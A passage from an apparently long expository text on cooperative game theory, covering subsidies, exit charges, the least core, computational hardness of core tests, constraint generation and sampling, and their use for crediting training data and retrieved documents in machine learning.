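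Half that contribution would have been enough. The team will hold together only if no pair pays more than $5 million. The limits for the three pairs add up to $15 million, but that sum counts each hospital twice, so the hospitals can pay at most $7.5 million in total, or $2.5 million each. The cost of stability is the remaining $1.5 million.

If the hospitals split up and buy two standard machines, they pay $10 million. With the mayor's subsidy, the hospitals and taxpayers together pay $9 million, so the city as a whole saves $1 million. But the subsidy takes $1.5 million from the city's own budget, and it is a bad idea if raising that money does more than $1 million of harm elsewhere. In the three-firm game, a client has reason to pay the 5 if it values the full project at least 5 more than the version A and B would deliver.

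A funder may have to pay more if the members have already agreed on a division and none will accept a cut. In the three-firm game, the subsidy then has to cover the whole excess of AB, which is 20 under the equal split and 11⅔ under the Shapley value. If the firms also insist on dividing the subsidy by the Shapley value, each gets a third of it, and the subsidy needed rises from 11⅔ to 17.5.

The least-core division needs only the minimum subsidy of 5, because adding 1⅔ to each payment gives (55, 45, 25). In *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games*, Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia prove that least-core divisions are always among the cheapest to stabilize when there are at most three players. They conjecture that this holds for any number of players.

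When the core is not empty, an authority may be able to take money from the team without causing any group to leave. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (Zou, Uetz and colleagues, 2023) examines how much it could take in minimum-cost networks like the one that connects three cities to a power plant. That network costs 150. The three pairs of cities could connect themselves for 150, 130 and 150, so by the same reasoning as for the hospitals, the three cities together would pay up to 215. The authority could therefore impose a tax of up to 65 without giving any group a reason to build its own network.

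### How large a subsidy a team could need

A funder may want to know the worst-case subsidy before anyone has estimated every coalition's value. To assess it, Bachrach and colleagues compare the total payment a team needs, including the subsidy, with what the team earns. They assume that no coalition has a negative value.

If adding members never reduces a coalition's value, a total payout of n times v(N) is always enough, because the funder can then give every player v(N), and no coalition could earn more than that. Some games need the full amount, such as one in which each player could earn the whole reward alone, but those players have little reason to work as one team.

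In superadditive games, the limit falls to √n times v(N). For these games, the proof needs to consider only balanced weights for which every two coalitions with positive weight share a member. Since no coalition earns more than v(N), the total payment is at most v(N) times the sum of the weights. The rest of the proof shows that this sum is at most √n.

Suppose some coalition T with positive weight has at most √n members. Every other coalition with positive weight shares a member with T, so if we add up the weights of the coalitions that each member of T belongs to, we count every weight at least once. Each member contributes exactly 1 to this total, so the weights sum to at most the size of T, which is at most √n.

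Now suppose that every coalition with positive weight has more than √n members. Multiplying each weight by its coalition's size and adding the results gives n, because each of the n players again contributes 1. Since every size is greater than √n, the weights sum to less than n/√n = √n.

Some games come close to this limit. Suppose seven specialists can work on a project that pays 1, and a group can complete it only if it contains one of these seven teams:

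123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356.

Every two teams share exactly one member, so two separate groups can never both complete the project, and the game is therefore superadditive. A stable list of payments must give each team at least 1. Each specialist belongs to three teams, so adding up the seven teams' requirements counts every payment three times. The total payment must therefore be at least 7/3, and paying each specialist 1/3 achieves this. The subsidy is 4/3, which is more than the project itself earns.

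These teams form a projective plane, an arrangement of points and lines in which every two lines meet at exactly one point. For any prime number q, there is a projective plane with q² + q + 1 points and q + 1 points on each line. If the points are players and the lines are teams, the total payment required is q + 1/(q + 1) times the reward. This multiple is always within 1 of √n, where n is the number of players. With 57 players, for example, the total is 7.125 times the reward, while √57 is about 7.55.

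Smaller teams have a lower limit on the total payout needed to hold them together. Three players in a superadditive game need at most 1.5 times their joint reward, and the three firms need only 1.04 times theirs.

The limit is also much lower if a group's value depends only on its size. The smallest stable payments then give every player the same amount, which is the highest value per member that any group could earn. If the total were smaller, the lowest-paid players could earn more by leaving together in a group of the size that achieves this value.

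If the game is also superadditive, the total is always less than twice v(N). The exact bound depends on k, the number of players in the group with the highest value per member. If k is more than half of n, the total is at most n/k times v(N), and n/k is at most 2 − 2/(n + 1). If k is at most half of n, the players can form two or more separate groups of that size. The full team must earn at least as much as all of those groups combined, so the total is less than 1.5 times v(N).

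A majority vote with an odd number of voters reaches the limit. If a committee of nine needs five votes to win a prize of 1, keeping the members together takes total payments of 9/5, so the subsidy is 4/5. If the committee needs eight votes, a subsidy of 1/8 is enough.

When members have different numbers of votes, a funder can give each member their votes divided by the number needed to win, up to a maximum of 1. Every winning group then receives at least 1. Bachrach and colleagues prove that the total given out is never more than twice the smallest stable total. For example, three parties with 3, 2 and 2 votes that need 4 to win would get ¾, ½ and ½, for a total of 1.75, compared with a minimum of 1.5.

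Teams that share costs have a better worst case than teams that share earnings. Suppose that adding members never lowers the cost, and that serving two groups together never costs more than serving them separately. The members can then always cover at least 1/(ln n + 1) of the cost without giving any group a reason to leave. For 20 members this is about a quarter, so the funder pays at most three quarters of the bill. By comparison, a superadditive team of 20 that shares earnings could need a subsidy of more than twice its reward, and the √n limit allows almost 3.5 times. If the cost of a cost-sharing team also depends only on the number of members, they can always cover more than half of it. The three hospitals can cover 83 percent of their cost.

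### Exit penalties, alone or with a subsidy

An exit penalty needs no outside money as long as it works, but someone has to be able to enforce it. Partners usually rely on a termination fee and the courts. In the wireless network that Yerramalli and colleagues study, the receiver could enforce the penalty. If a group of transmitters stopped cooperating with the others, the receiver could refuse to decode the higher rates the group would have gained by leaving.

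In the hospital example, the mayor could charge $1 million to any group that bought its own machine. A pair that left would then pay $6 million in total, the same as two hospitals pay together if all three share the $9 million equally. This would save taxpayers the $1.5 million subsidy, but the mayor would need legal power over the hospitals' purchases.

The exit charge should not be much higher than necessary, because a large one also makes bad divisions stable. In the three-firm game, a charge of 20 makes the equal split stable, but a charge of 100 also makes a division that gives the whole 120 to C stable. A and B would be unwise to sign an agreement with a charge that large before settling how to divide the reward.

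The smallest charge that works is the least-core value, ε. Adding ε to each of the n players' payments in a least-core division removes every coalition's gain from leaving, so the cost of stability is at most nε. This is often more than a team needs. For the three firms, nε is 10, which is more than necessary because each pair would receive two extra payments of 3⅓ when one is enough.

If we start with stable payments that include the smallest subsidy, Δ, and then take the subsidy back equally, each player loses Δ/n. A coalition smaller than the full team has at most n − 1 members, so it loses at most (n − 1)Δ/n. An exit charge of that size would therefore keep everyone on the team. Since ε is the smallest charge that does so, Δ is at least nε/(n − 1). When the core is empty, the smallest subsidy is therefore larger than the smallest charge.

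For superadditive games, Meir and colleagues lower the upper limit on the subsidy from nε to √n × ε. When any group that leaves is charged ε, the full team has a stable division, so Σ δ(S)[v(S) − ε] is at most v(N) for the weights δ(S) that determine the subsidy. The subsidy, Σ δ(S)v(S) − v(N), is therefore at most ε times the sum of the weights, and that sum is at most √n.

| Game | Smallest charge, ε | Lower limit on subsidy | Smallest subsidy | Upper limit, √n × ε |
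|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms | 3.33 | 5 | 5 | 5.77 |
| Four players sharing 60 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Seven specialists | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.51 |

If the charge is per member, the cost of stability is exactly n times the smallest charge that works. For the three firms, that charge is 1⅔, so the cost of stability is 5. A team can therefore finance its own subsidy if an authority can tax members who leave. Suppose the authority collects 1⅔ from every firm, whether or not it stays, and pays the total of 5 to the firms only if all three work together. After the tax, A and B would have 96⅔ between them whether they stayed or left. Bachrach and colleagues credit C. Bejan and J. Gómez with the idea of taxing the players to raise the money.

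The charge can also be a percentage. Zou and colleagues show that finding the smallest percentage surcharge on separate arrangements is equivalent to finding the cost of stability. A 20 percent surcharge on the standard X-ray machine raises its price to $6 million, which has the same effect as the fixed $1 million fee. For the three firms, the corresponding charge is a 4 percent levy on whatever a departing group earns, which supports the division (52.8, 43.2, 24).

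A team can combine a subsidy with an exit charge if the largest charge it can enforce is too small to work alone. A charge of ε lowers the claim of each pair of firms by ε, so satisfying all three pairs takes 125 − 1.5ε. The required subsidy is therefore 5 − 1.5ε, and each unit of exit charge saves the funder 1.5 units. If the courts would enforce a termination fee of 2 but nothing higher, a subsidy of 2 would cover the rest, and payments of (54, 44, 24) would be stable.

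### When only some groups can leave

The worst cases above assume that any group can leave together. In practice, people may have trouble organizing a large departure, or may not know one another well enough to plan one. Such limits can greatly reduce the subsidy needed to keep the team together.

Meir and colleagues give limits on the total payment for several such cases in superadditive games. If only groups of up to k people can leave, the payment never needs to exceed k times v(N). If only individuals and pairs can leave, it never needs to exceed 1.5 times v(N). If the team consists of fixed departments and people can leave only with colleagues from their own department, the limit is v(N) times the square root of the size of the largest department. For a team of 100 people in departments of up to nine, this reduces the limit from ten times v(N) to three times.

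A superadditive team needs no subsidy if its communication network is a tree, such as the line B–A–C, and only connected groups can form. Adding a single loop to the network can make a subsidy necessary, but the total payment never has to be more than twice the reward.

For example, suppose nine people sit in a ring and any five neighbors in a row can win a prize of 1. Every such group must receive at least 1 to stay. The smallest total that achieves this is 1.8, or 1/5 per person, so the team needs a subsidy of 0.8. Removing one link turns the ring into a line, where any five neighbors in a row include the person in the middle. Giving that person the whole prize then holds the team together with no subsidy.

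Meir, Zick and colleagues extend this to networks with many loops in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks*. They use treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. To find it, we cover the network with overlapping clusters of people and arrange the clusters in a tree. Any two directly linked people must share a cluster, and the clusters containing any one person must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest cluster minus 1, in the arrangement that makes this number smallest. A tree with at least one link has treewidth 1, and a ring has treewidth 2.

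If the treewidth is k, the total payment never needs to be more than k + 1 times what the players could earn in the best arrangement of teams. To see why, suppose each coalition is worth either 0 or 1. We choose one cluster as the root and work towards it from the outer clusters. At each cluster, we check whether the people still present in that branch of the tree include a winning coalition. If they do, we pay 1 to each person still present in the cluster, then remove everyone in the branch.

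Every winning coalition includes someone who is paid, because its members are connected and it cannot extend beyond a branch without including someone from the cluster at the top. The procedure removes the people in a branch before moving on, so each round of payments corresponds to a separate winning coalition. The players could therefore have won at least one prize per round, and each round pays at most k + 1 people. Meir and colleagues extend the result to games with other values by splitting them into simpler games of this kind.

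The limit is the best possible for any treewidth of 2 or more. If the clusters can form a line without branches, the limit falls from k + 1 to k, where k is the width of that arrangement. The ring of nine fits this case, with a limit of 2.

Limiting each person to a few contacts does not limit the payment needed to hold a team together. Meir and colleagues construct networks in which nobody has more than six direct links, yet the required payment can be any multiple of the reward. A manager estimating how much instability a network allows therefore needs to look at how its loops overlap, as well as how many people each member talks to.

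### Splitting into smaller teams

Sometimes a full team is unstable because its members would earn more in total by splitting into smaller teams. In an advertising example from Meir and colleagues, companies A, B and C could earn $12 million from a joint campaign. A and B could earn $10 million without C, and any company could earn $4 million alone. A subsidy of $2 million would make the joint campaign stable, with payments of $5 million to A, $5 million to B and $4 million to C. But the companies could get the same amounts without a subsidy if A and B ran one campaign and C ran another. The subsidy makes sense only if the funder has another reason to want a joint campaign.

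Theorists test such arrangements with a version of the core that allows coalition structures. An outcome is a split into teams and a list of payments, with each team paying out exactly what it earns. The outcome is in the core with coalition structures if, for every possible coalition, its members' payments add up to at least its value. This includes coalitions with members from different teams. The split in the advertising example passes this test.

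Splitting a team often helps when each group can do only one job at a time. Bachrach and colleagues discuss workers who face several identical tasks. Suppose any two workers can complete a task worth 1, and a larger group still completes only one. Four workers in a single team earn 1, and the core is empty. If they split into two pairs, they earn 2, and paying each worker ½ is stable. Five workers can also earn 2 by splitting into two pairs and a spare worker, but they have the same problem as the five-person treasure expedition and still need a subsidy of ½.

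A team can check whether some split into separate teams is stable by replacing each coalition's value with the most its members could earn however they grouped themselves, then applying the usual core test. The √n limit also applies, measured against the earnings of the best split.

But no split of the players can restore stability in a superadditive game with an empty core. Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, give a short proof. In a stable outcome, the payments add up to what the chosen teams earn, and every possible team receives at least its value. The payments therefore add up to at least what any other split would earn, so the chosen split earns at least as much as any other, including the undivided full team. In a superadditive game no split earns more than the full team, so the payments add up to exactly v(N) and are themselves a core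 division. If the core is empty, no such payments exist. This is why C can make an offer however A and B divide the 100.

Lee and colleagues therefore study a weaker kind of stability, which considers only departures by groups whose members all belong to the same team. A and B pass this test with 50 each, because neither could earn anything alone. The test does not account for C's offers, so it is appropriate only if A and B cannot work with outsiders, for example because of an exclusive contract. At least one way of dividing people into teams always passes, since a team of one has nobody who could leave it.

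The reward lost by accepting this weaker stability varies widely. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a player alone earns nothing, any two of the three players earn 10, and all three earn 12. The best split of the players that meets this weaker condition earns 10, nearly 17 percent less than all three earn together. The three firms lose the same share by settling for 100 instead of 120.

In games with many small projects, the loss from splitting the full team can be tiny. Lee and colleagues ran simulations in which each player had a budget and a list of indivisible projects, and teams could pool their budgets to fund more of them. With eight players and full pooling, the full team could earn 5,609 but had no stable division. Two separate teams that passed the weaker test earned 5,606. This was the only loss among the games they solved completely, which had up to 16 players.

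In another set of games, a team could use only half of its members' combined capacity on any project that two or more of them could access. The best arrangements then consisted mostly of pairs and people working alone, and the researchers could make these stable without any loss in every game they solved. However, they tested only one random game for each team size and pooling rule, so the results show that this can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

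If splitting into smaller teams loses 3 out of 5,609, it is probably cheaper than arranging a subsidy or enforcing a penalty. The three firms, however, would lose 20 by splitting. If a court can hold A and B to an exclusive contract, it can probably also enforce a charge of 3⅓ for leaving the full team, which would let the firms keep the 20.

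## Running the tests on large teams

Somebody has to value every coalition before a funder can set the smallest subsidy or a court can set the smallest exit charge. A team of n players has 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which is 1,048,575 for 20 players and more than a billion for 30.

Calculating the value of a single coalition can take a lot of work. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, give the example of trucking companies that pool their trucks and deliveries. Valuing one coalition means planning the cheapest routes for its combined fleet, which is a hard problem in itself. If the players are employees, faster computers may not help, because nobody has observed what each part of a department would produce without the rest. Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, consider this lack of information a greater obstacle to using the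 core than the difficulty of the calculations.

The calculations also slow down quickly as players are added, even when all the values are known. Kera and colleagues computed the nucleolus in about 1 second with 9 players and 45 seconds with 13, while the 16-player game described earlier took more than half an hour on average.

### Which questions are hard

A vote among 100 parties has about 10³⁰ possible coalitions, but each party's votes and the total needed to win, 101 numbers in all, describe it completely. For a large game, a computer needs a method that works directly from such a short description. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length. Nobody knows an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would make it possible to solve a huge range of other problems efficiently.

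Conitzer and Sandholm describe a superadditive game by listing only the coalitions whose members gain by working together. Any other coalition's value is the highest total its members can earn by splitting into listed groups. For example, two delivery firms in different cities would gain nothing by merging, so nobody needs to plan their joint routes.

This description makes a proposed division easy to check, because we need to check only the coalitions on the list. If any other coalition earns its value by splitting into listed groups and receives less than that value, at least one of those groups must also receive less than its own value.

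Deciding whether any core division exists is much harder. Suppose a team consists of six workers and two managers. Certain trios of workers can earn 3. All six workers can earn 12 with either manager, and the two managers can earn 12 without any workers. Each player belongs to exactly two of these three coalitions worth 12, so a stable division needs a total of at least 18. The team can earn that much only if the managers work together and the workers split into two of the permitted trios. Paying each worker 1 and each manager 6 is then stable. If no such split exists, the team earns at most 15, so the core is empty.

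We can find the trios by hand for six workers, but with hundreds of workers and thousands of permitted trios, deciding whether some of the trios together include everyone exactly once is a well-known NP-hard problem. The hard part is computing v(N), the amount the full team can earn. If v(N) is given, we can quickly check whether a stable division exists by solving a linear program with one inequality per listed coalition.

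The same shortcut does not work for the least core, because checking only the listed coalitions can understate the largest excess. If two listed coalitions with no members in common each have an excess of 3, their union has an excess of at least 6.

In other games, even checking a division is hard. A single blocking coalition proves that a division is unstable, but there may be no short proof that no coalition blocks it. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) lists several hardness results, including a proof that computing the least core is NP-hard for some scheduling problems even when all the numbers are small.

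Weighted voting is more forgiving. Both core tests only require finding the parties with a veto, which is easy however large the weights are.

Computing the least core of a vote is NP-hard if parties can have very large numbers of votes. Suppose the parties have 2K votes in total and need K to win a prize of 1. If some coalition has exactly K votes, that coalition and the remaining parties can each win. However the prize is divided, one of them gets at most half, so the least-core value is at least ½. If no coalition has exactly K votes, paying the parties in proportion to their votes gives every winning coalition more than half, so the least-core value is below ½. If we could compute the least-core value, we could therefore tell whether the parties can be split into two groups with equal votes, which is an NP-hard problem.

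Bachrach and colleagues show that the smallest subsidy is also hard to compute when the weights are large. They give an efficient method for small weights and a method that approximates the subsidy to any chosen accuracy for large weights.

| Question | Coalition list | Voting, large weights | Voting, small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this division in the core? | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Does the core contain any division? | Hard, but easy if v(N) is known | Easy | Easy |
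| What is the least-core value? | Hard | Hard | Easy |

### Adding coalitions only when they matter

The linear program for the least core has an inequality for every coalition, but usually only a few of them determine the answer. Constraint generation finds them without writing out the rest. We solve the program with a few coalitions, then search all coalitions for the one with the largest excess under the resulting division. If that excess is higher than the program's ε, we add the coalition and solve again. Otherwise we stop.

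Leaving out inequalities can only lower the program's ε, so its answer is at most the true least-core value. The largest excess under any division is at least that value. If a division's largest excess equals the program's answer, the division is in the least core.

Suppose parties A, B, C, D and E have 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes, and need 7 of the 12 to win a prize of 1. Nobody has a veto, so the core is empty. We allow no negative payments and begin with AB and BCD:

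| Coalitions in the program | Payments to A, B, C, D and E | ε | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BCD | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1, for ACE |
| AB, BCD, ACE | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0) | ⅓ | ⅔, for ADE |
| AB, BCD, ACE, ADE | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B belongs to both of the initial coalitions, so the program gives it the whole prize. But A, C and E can win without B, and adding their coalition spreads the payments. After we add one more coalition, no coalition has an excess above 0.4, so we have found the least core using 4 of the 31 coalitions. B gets no more than C or D despite having an extra vote, and E gets nothing.

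Every winning coalition is worth 1, so each search has to find the one that receives the least. A dynamic program, which builds the answer from smaller versions of the same problem, finds it by considering one party at a time. Let c(k) be the lowest total payment to any coalition of the parties considered so far that has at least k votes. When we reach a party with w votes and payment x, we can leave it out, which keeps the total at c(k), or include it, which gives x + c(k − w). We keep the lower total. If k − w is zero or less, no more votes are needed, so c(k − w) is 0.

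At the payments (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0), this gives the following totals. A dash means the parties so far do not have enough votes.

| Parties considered | 1 vote | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | – | – | – |
| A, B | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| A, B, C | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

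The last entry shows that some winning coalition receives a total payment of only ⅓. Working backwards, we find that E adds one vote and D adds two, both for no payment, and A adds the other four for ⅓. The coalition is therefore ADE, and its excess is ⅔.

For five parties, the table has more entries than a list of coalitions. But with 100 parties and a threshold of 5,000 votes, it has only 500,000 entries, far fewer than the number of coalitions. Small weights make the problem easy because they keep the table small. With 20-digit weights, it would have far too many columns.

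The number of rounds can also be a problem. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, prove a limit on the number of searches for games where each coalition either wins or loses and adding members never makes a winning coalition lose. Only minimal winning coalitions matter, meaning those that would lose if any member left. If the program starts without some of them, it needs at most one search for each missing coalition and one more to confirm the answer. The five parties have five minimal winning coalitions and we started with two, so the limit was four searches, and we needed three. But a large game can have an enormous number of these coalitions, so the limit does not guarantee a quick answer.

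### Sharing electricity

Constraint generation is especially useful when each value takes a long time to calculate. Electricity operators keep generating capacity in reserve in case, for example, there is less wind than forecast. Neighboring areas can save money by sharing reserves, but they must then hold back some capacity on the lines between them. *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (Karaca, Delikaraoglou and colleagues, 2019) cites a European Commission study that estimated the benefit of coordinated balancing at €1.7 billion to €3.8 billion over ten years.

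Karaca and colleagues value a coalition of areas by choosing how much line capacity to hold back, given how several later markets will respond under many wind scenarios. The core can be empty in realistic cases, so they use the least core and run this calculation only for the coalitions that constraint generation selects. They test the method on a system with three areas and nine nodes, and on a larger standard test network. Three areas have only six smaller coalitions, so the first test illustrates the method but cannot show a large reduction in computation.

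The researchers report that their method beats both the Shapley value and the nucleolus on stability, speed and fairness taken together. The nucleolus already makes the largest excess as small as possible, so the method's main advantages over it are speed and the regulator's freedom to choose a fairness rule within the least core.

The energy communities that Bigi and colleagues study have a similar problem, since valuing a group means working out how its members should run their equipment and share power. With 30 households, more than a billion groups could join the aggregator, and valuing them all at one second each would take 34 years. Groups without the aggregator earn nothing extra, so they need no calculation.

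One optimization can find the group with the largest excess without valuing each group separately. A group's value is the highest benefit its members could achieve, so the optimization can choose the members and their energy use together. It has a yes-or-no variable for each household and subtracts a household's payment only if that household joins. This is harder than valuing one known group, but constraint generation requires solving it only once per round.

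In small communities, a simple argument can replace the search. In one of Bigi and colleagues' examples, three producers can share 1, 2 and 3 units, and a consumer can use 5.5. Without fees, the community earns 5.5. Without the smallest producer, it would earn 5. That producer and the rest of the community therefore have only 0.5 to share beyond what they could earn separately, so no division can give every group a safety margin above 0.25. Paying each producer 0.25 and splitting the remaining 4.75 equally between the consumer and the aggregator achieves that margin.

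### Checking a random sample

If searching all coalitions is too difficult, we can draw some at random and solve the least-core program for those alone. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You’ll Love the Core*, work out how many are enough. Suppose we want at most a fraction δ of all coalitions to have an excess above the true least-core value, and accept a probability Δ of failing. The necessary sample is then proportional to

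(n + log(1/Δ))/δ².

Up to a constant factor, the formula gives about a million samples for 100 players with δ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.05, a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰ possible coalitions. For 20 players it gives 230,000, which is a substantial part of the total.

Harris and colleagues combine sampling with repeated searches and obtain a bound that grows roughly as n²/δ, which is better when δ is below 1/n. Yan and Procaccia also show that the sample need only grow with the logarithm of n if the excesses may be slightly higher than the least-core value. But approximating every coalition's excess under the nucleolus can take a sample that grows exponentially with the number of players.

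The guarantee covers most coalitions, but it does not limit the excess of the rest. With 20 players and δ = 0.01, more than 10,000 coalitions could have larger excesses, and any of them could break up the team. The program's ε can't be used to detect this problem, because omitting coalitions can lower ε but never raise it.

How we draw the sample also matters. The 190 possible pairs make up only 0.02 percent of the coalitions in a team of 20, so a division could fail every pair and still satisfy almost all coalitions. Yan and Procaccia's guarantee holds however the team chooses to draw coalitions, so a manager who worries about pairs or departments leaving should draw those more often.

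Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, avoid the linear program. In the simplest version of their method, they draw a coalition. If its k members are jointly short by d, they raise each member's payment by d/k. They then adjust the payments so that none is negative and they add up to the joint reward, and repeat with another coalition. A more elaborate version also adjusts ε.

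They compared the elaborate version with sampled linear programs on 2,500 random votes among 100 parties, giving both methods the same amount of time. The linear programs used between 500 and 16,000 coalitions. The largest excess was usually smaller with the elaborate version, although the linear programs sometimes did better when the winning threshold was close to half the expected total vote.

Gemp and colleagues estimated the largest excess from another sample, of 50,000 coalitions. Such estimates can be badly wrong. If a coin flip decides whether each party joins, a typical coalition has about half the votes. When winning takes 80 percent, fewer than one coalition in a million would win, so a sample of 50,000 would probably contain only losers and every division would look stable. In their experiments, each party had at most 100 votes, so the dynamic program described earlier could find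 the largest excess exactly, using a table of fewer than half a million entries.

Camacho and colleagues use linear programs differently, to map a core that is known to exist. They keep every coalition's inequality as a constraint and repeatedly maximize a randomly weighted sum of the payments. Each solution is a corner of the core, and they use the region spanned by the corners they find as an estimate of the whole core.

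When the three firms have 126 to share and v(AB) is 90, for example, the core is a triangle with corners at (56, 46, 24), (56, 34, 36) and (44, 46, 36). If the method found only the first two corners, the estimate would be the line between them and would wrongly exclude (52, 42, 32), the center of the triangle. The estimate never includes an unstable division. But the method still needs the value of every coalition, which is the main obstacle for large teams.

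### The coalition that a sample misses

Leaving one coalition out of the test can reverse the result. In Kera and colleagues' six-input game, the four useful inputs earn a bonus of 60 when the two distractors are absent, and the distractors do harm only by removing that bonus.

If a sample omits only the coalition of the four useful inputs, each of the other 61 smaller coalitions is worth exactly the sum of its members' separate contributions. The program then returns (6, 8, 12, 14, 5, 5) with an ε of zero. Each distractor gets a credit of 5 instead of the penalty of 10 it gets under the nucleolus. This division gives the 61 sampled coalitions their full value, but leaves the omitted one short by 60, twice the shortfall in the true least core. A random sample of six coalitions would miss the coalition of useful inputs about 90 percent of the time.

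Kera and colleagues studied this problem in 60 larger games with 10 or 14 players. They scored how well each method ranked the distractors below everyone else, with 1 as a perfect score. When the methods used all coalitions, both the least-core division with the smallest sum of squares and the entropic least core scored 1. When they used a 10 percent sample of coalitions, the scores fell to 0.88 and 0.86, respectively. The scores for picking out useful players fell only to 0.98, because useful players help in so many coalitions that almost any sample shows it.

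Mistaken values can distort the result as much as missing ones. Harris and colleagues describe a game that a coalition wins only if it includes every player in the first half of the team, while the second half add nothing. Each player in the first half has a veto, so the least-core value is zero. If the estimate wrongly shows that the second half can also win by itself, two separate groups can each claim the whole prize, and the least-core value rises to ½. With 20 players, this error affects only about one coalition in a thousand.

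### Giving credit to data and text

Machine learning has many large games whose values a computer can test. One can value a set of training examples by training a model on that set alone and measuring its accuracy, or a set of web pages by asking a language model to answer a question using only those pages.

A training example or a paragraph cannot leave for a better offer as firm C can, so a positive excess shows that a group has received too little credit for what it could achieve, but does not predict a breakup. Yan and Procaccia argue that the people who supply the data could withdraw it, which makes the incentive to leave somewhat more realistic. But the value of a set of web pages is what an AI company could earn by using just those pages, and their owners could claim that amount only if this company or another would pay it.

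Researchers often test how credit was assigned to training examples by removing those with the most credit and retraining the model. If the credit is accurate, the model should get much worse. Gemp and colleagues found that the least core identified more important examples than the Shapley value in data on house prices and diabetes. The Shapley value did better on Chatbot Arena, a set of human comparisons between answers from 20 language models, where each comparison is a player. Both methods were limited to 50,000 evaluations, so these results compare the approximations as well as the principles behind them.

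Kera and colleagues ran a similar test with the entropic least core. On one dataset, removing the examples ranked highest by the entropic least core lowered average accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points more than removing those ranked highest by the Shapley value. On another, the difference was only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

Harris and colleagues assign credit to documents that a language model uses to answer a question. A set of documents is worth 1 if the model answers correctly from that set alone, and 0 otherwise. Each test takes two calls to a model, one to answer and one to grade the answer. With 32 documents per question, they compared several methods on existing research questions:

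| Method | Typical number of calls | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of up to 4,096 sets | 8,192 | about 0.64 |
| Constraint generation, random search | about 2,200 | about 0.64 |
| Constraint generation, search by a language model | 64–145 | 0.51–0.80 |

The range in the last row covers several versions of the method and a second set of questions created by the researchers. With ten documents, constraint generation needed 30 to 60 calls to match the result that sampling reached with about 1,000. Asking a language model to assign the credit in one call did surprisingly well, with an average shortfall within about 20 percent of the sampling result on the existing questions.

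Random sampling also gave some credit to 72 percent of the irrelevant documents. Most sampled sets contained both useful and irrelevant documents, and the program could satisfy the constraint for such a set by crediting either kind. When a language model chose which sets to test, at most 2 percent of the irrelevant documents received credit, but up to 47 percent of the documents that could answer the question on their own received none.

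The shortfalls in the table leave out the worst 1 percent of a separate sample of sets. Harris and colleagues had good reason to exclude these sets, since one lucky answer from the model's general knowledge could make a useless set look useful. But excluding them could also hide a rare set that matters.

Their method limits every document's credit to between 0 and 1. Kera and colleagues exclude it from their comparison because it cannot give a distractor negative credit. In the six-input game, if no payment can be negative, the best division gives each distractor zero and leaves the four useful inputs short by 50 instead of 30. An input with no effect would also get zero, so the payments could not distinguish harmful inputs from useless ones.

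An experiment with images provides some evidence that distractors matter. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog picture and 30 percent of the cat pictures. The marker made the classifier more confident that a picture showed a cat when little of the cat was visible, but less confident when most of it was. The Shapley value usually gave the marker more credit than the least core did.

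They found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. When much of a stove was visible, adding the fire lowered the classifier's score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley value still credited the fire with 3.60, compared with 0.85 for the least core.

The least core can give a distractor at most its effect on the complete picture plus the least-core value, because the rest of the picture must receive at least its own value minus the least-core value. A distractor can therefore still get positive credit if the least-core value is large. Nagarajan and colleagues also had to sample coalitions. In the marker experiment, they treated each picture's 64 patches as players and tested 6,400 of the roughly 18 quintillion possible coalitions.

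Whether to allow negative credit depends on what the credit is for. Someone investigating a model's wrong answer needs to know which passages contributed to the error, and a minimum of zero hides that. A company paying authors has good reason to keep the minimum, because few authors would agree to pay when their work is retrieved. But Kera and colleagues tested constructed games, tables of data and training examples, so it is unclear how well negative credit would identify misleading passages of text.

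Text adds another difficulty, because a misleading passage can lead a model to the right answer. One question in Harris and colleagues' data is how old a woman's mother was when she gave birth to her. The answer is 21, and an irrelevant document contains the phrase "21-year-old twins". A model that guessed from that phrase would be correct, and the document would appear to deserve credit.
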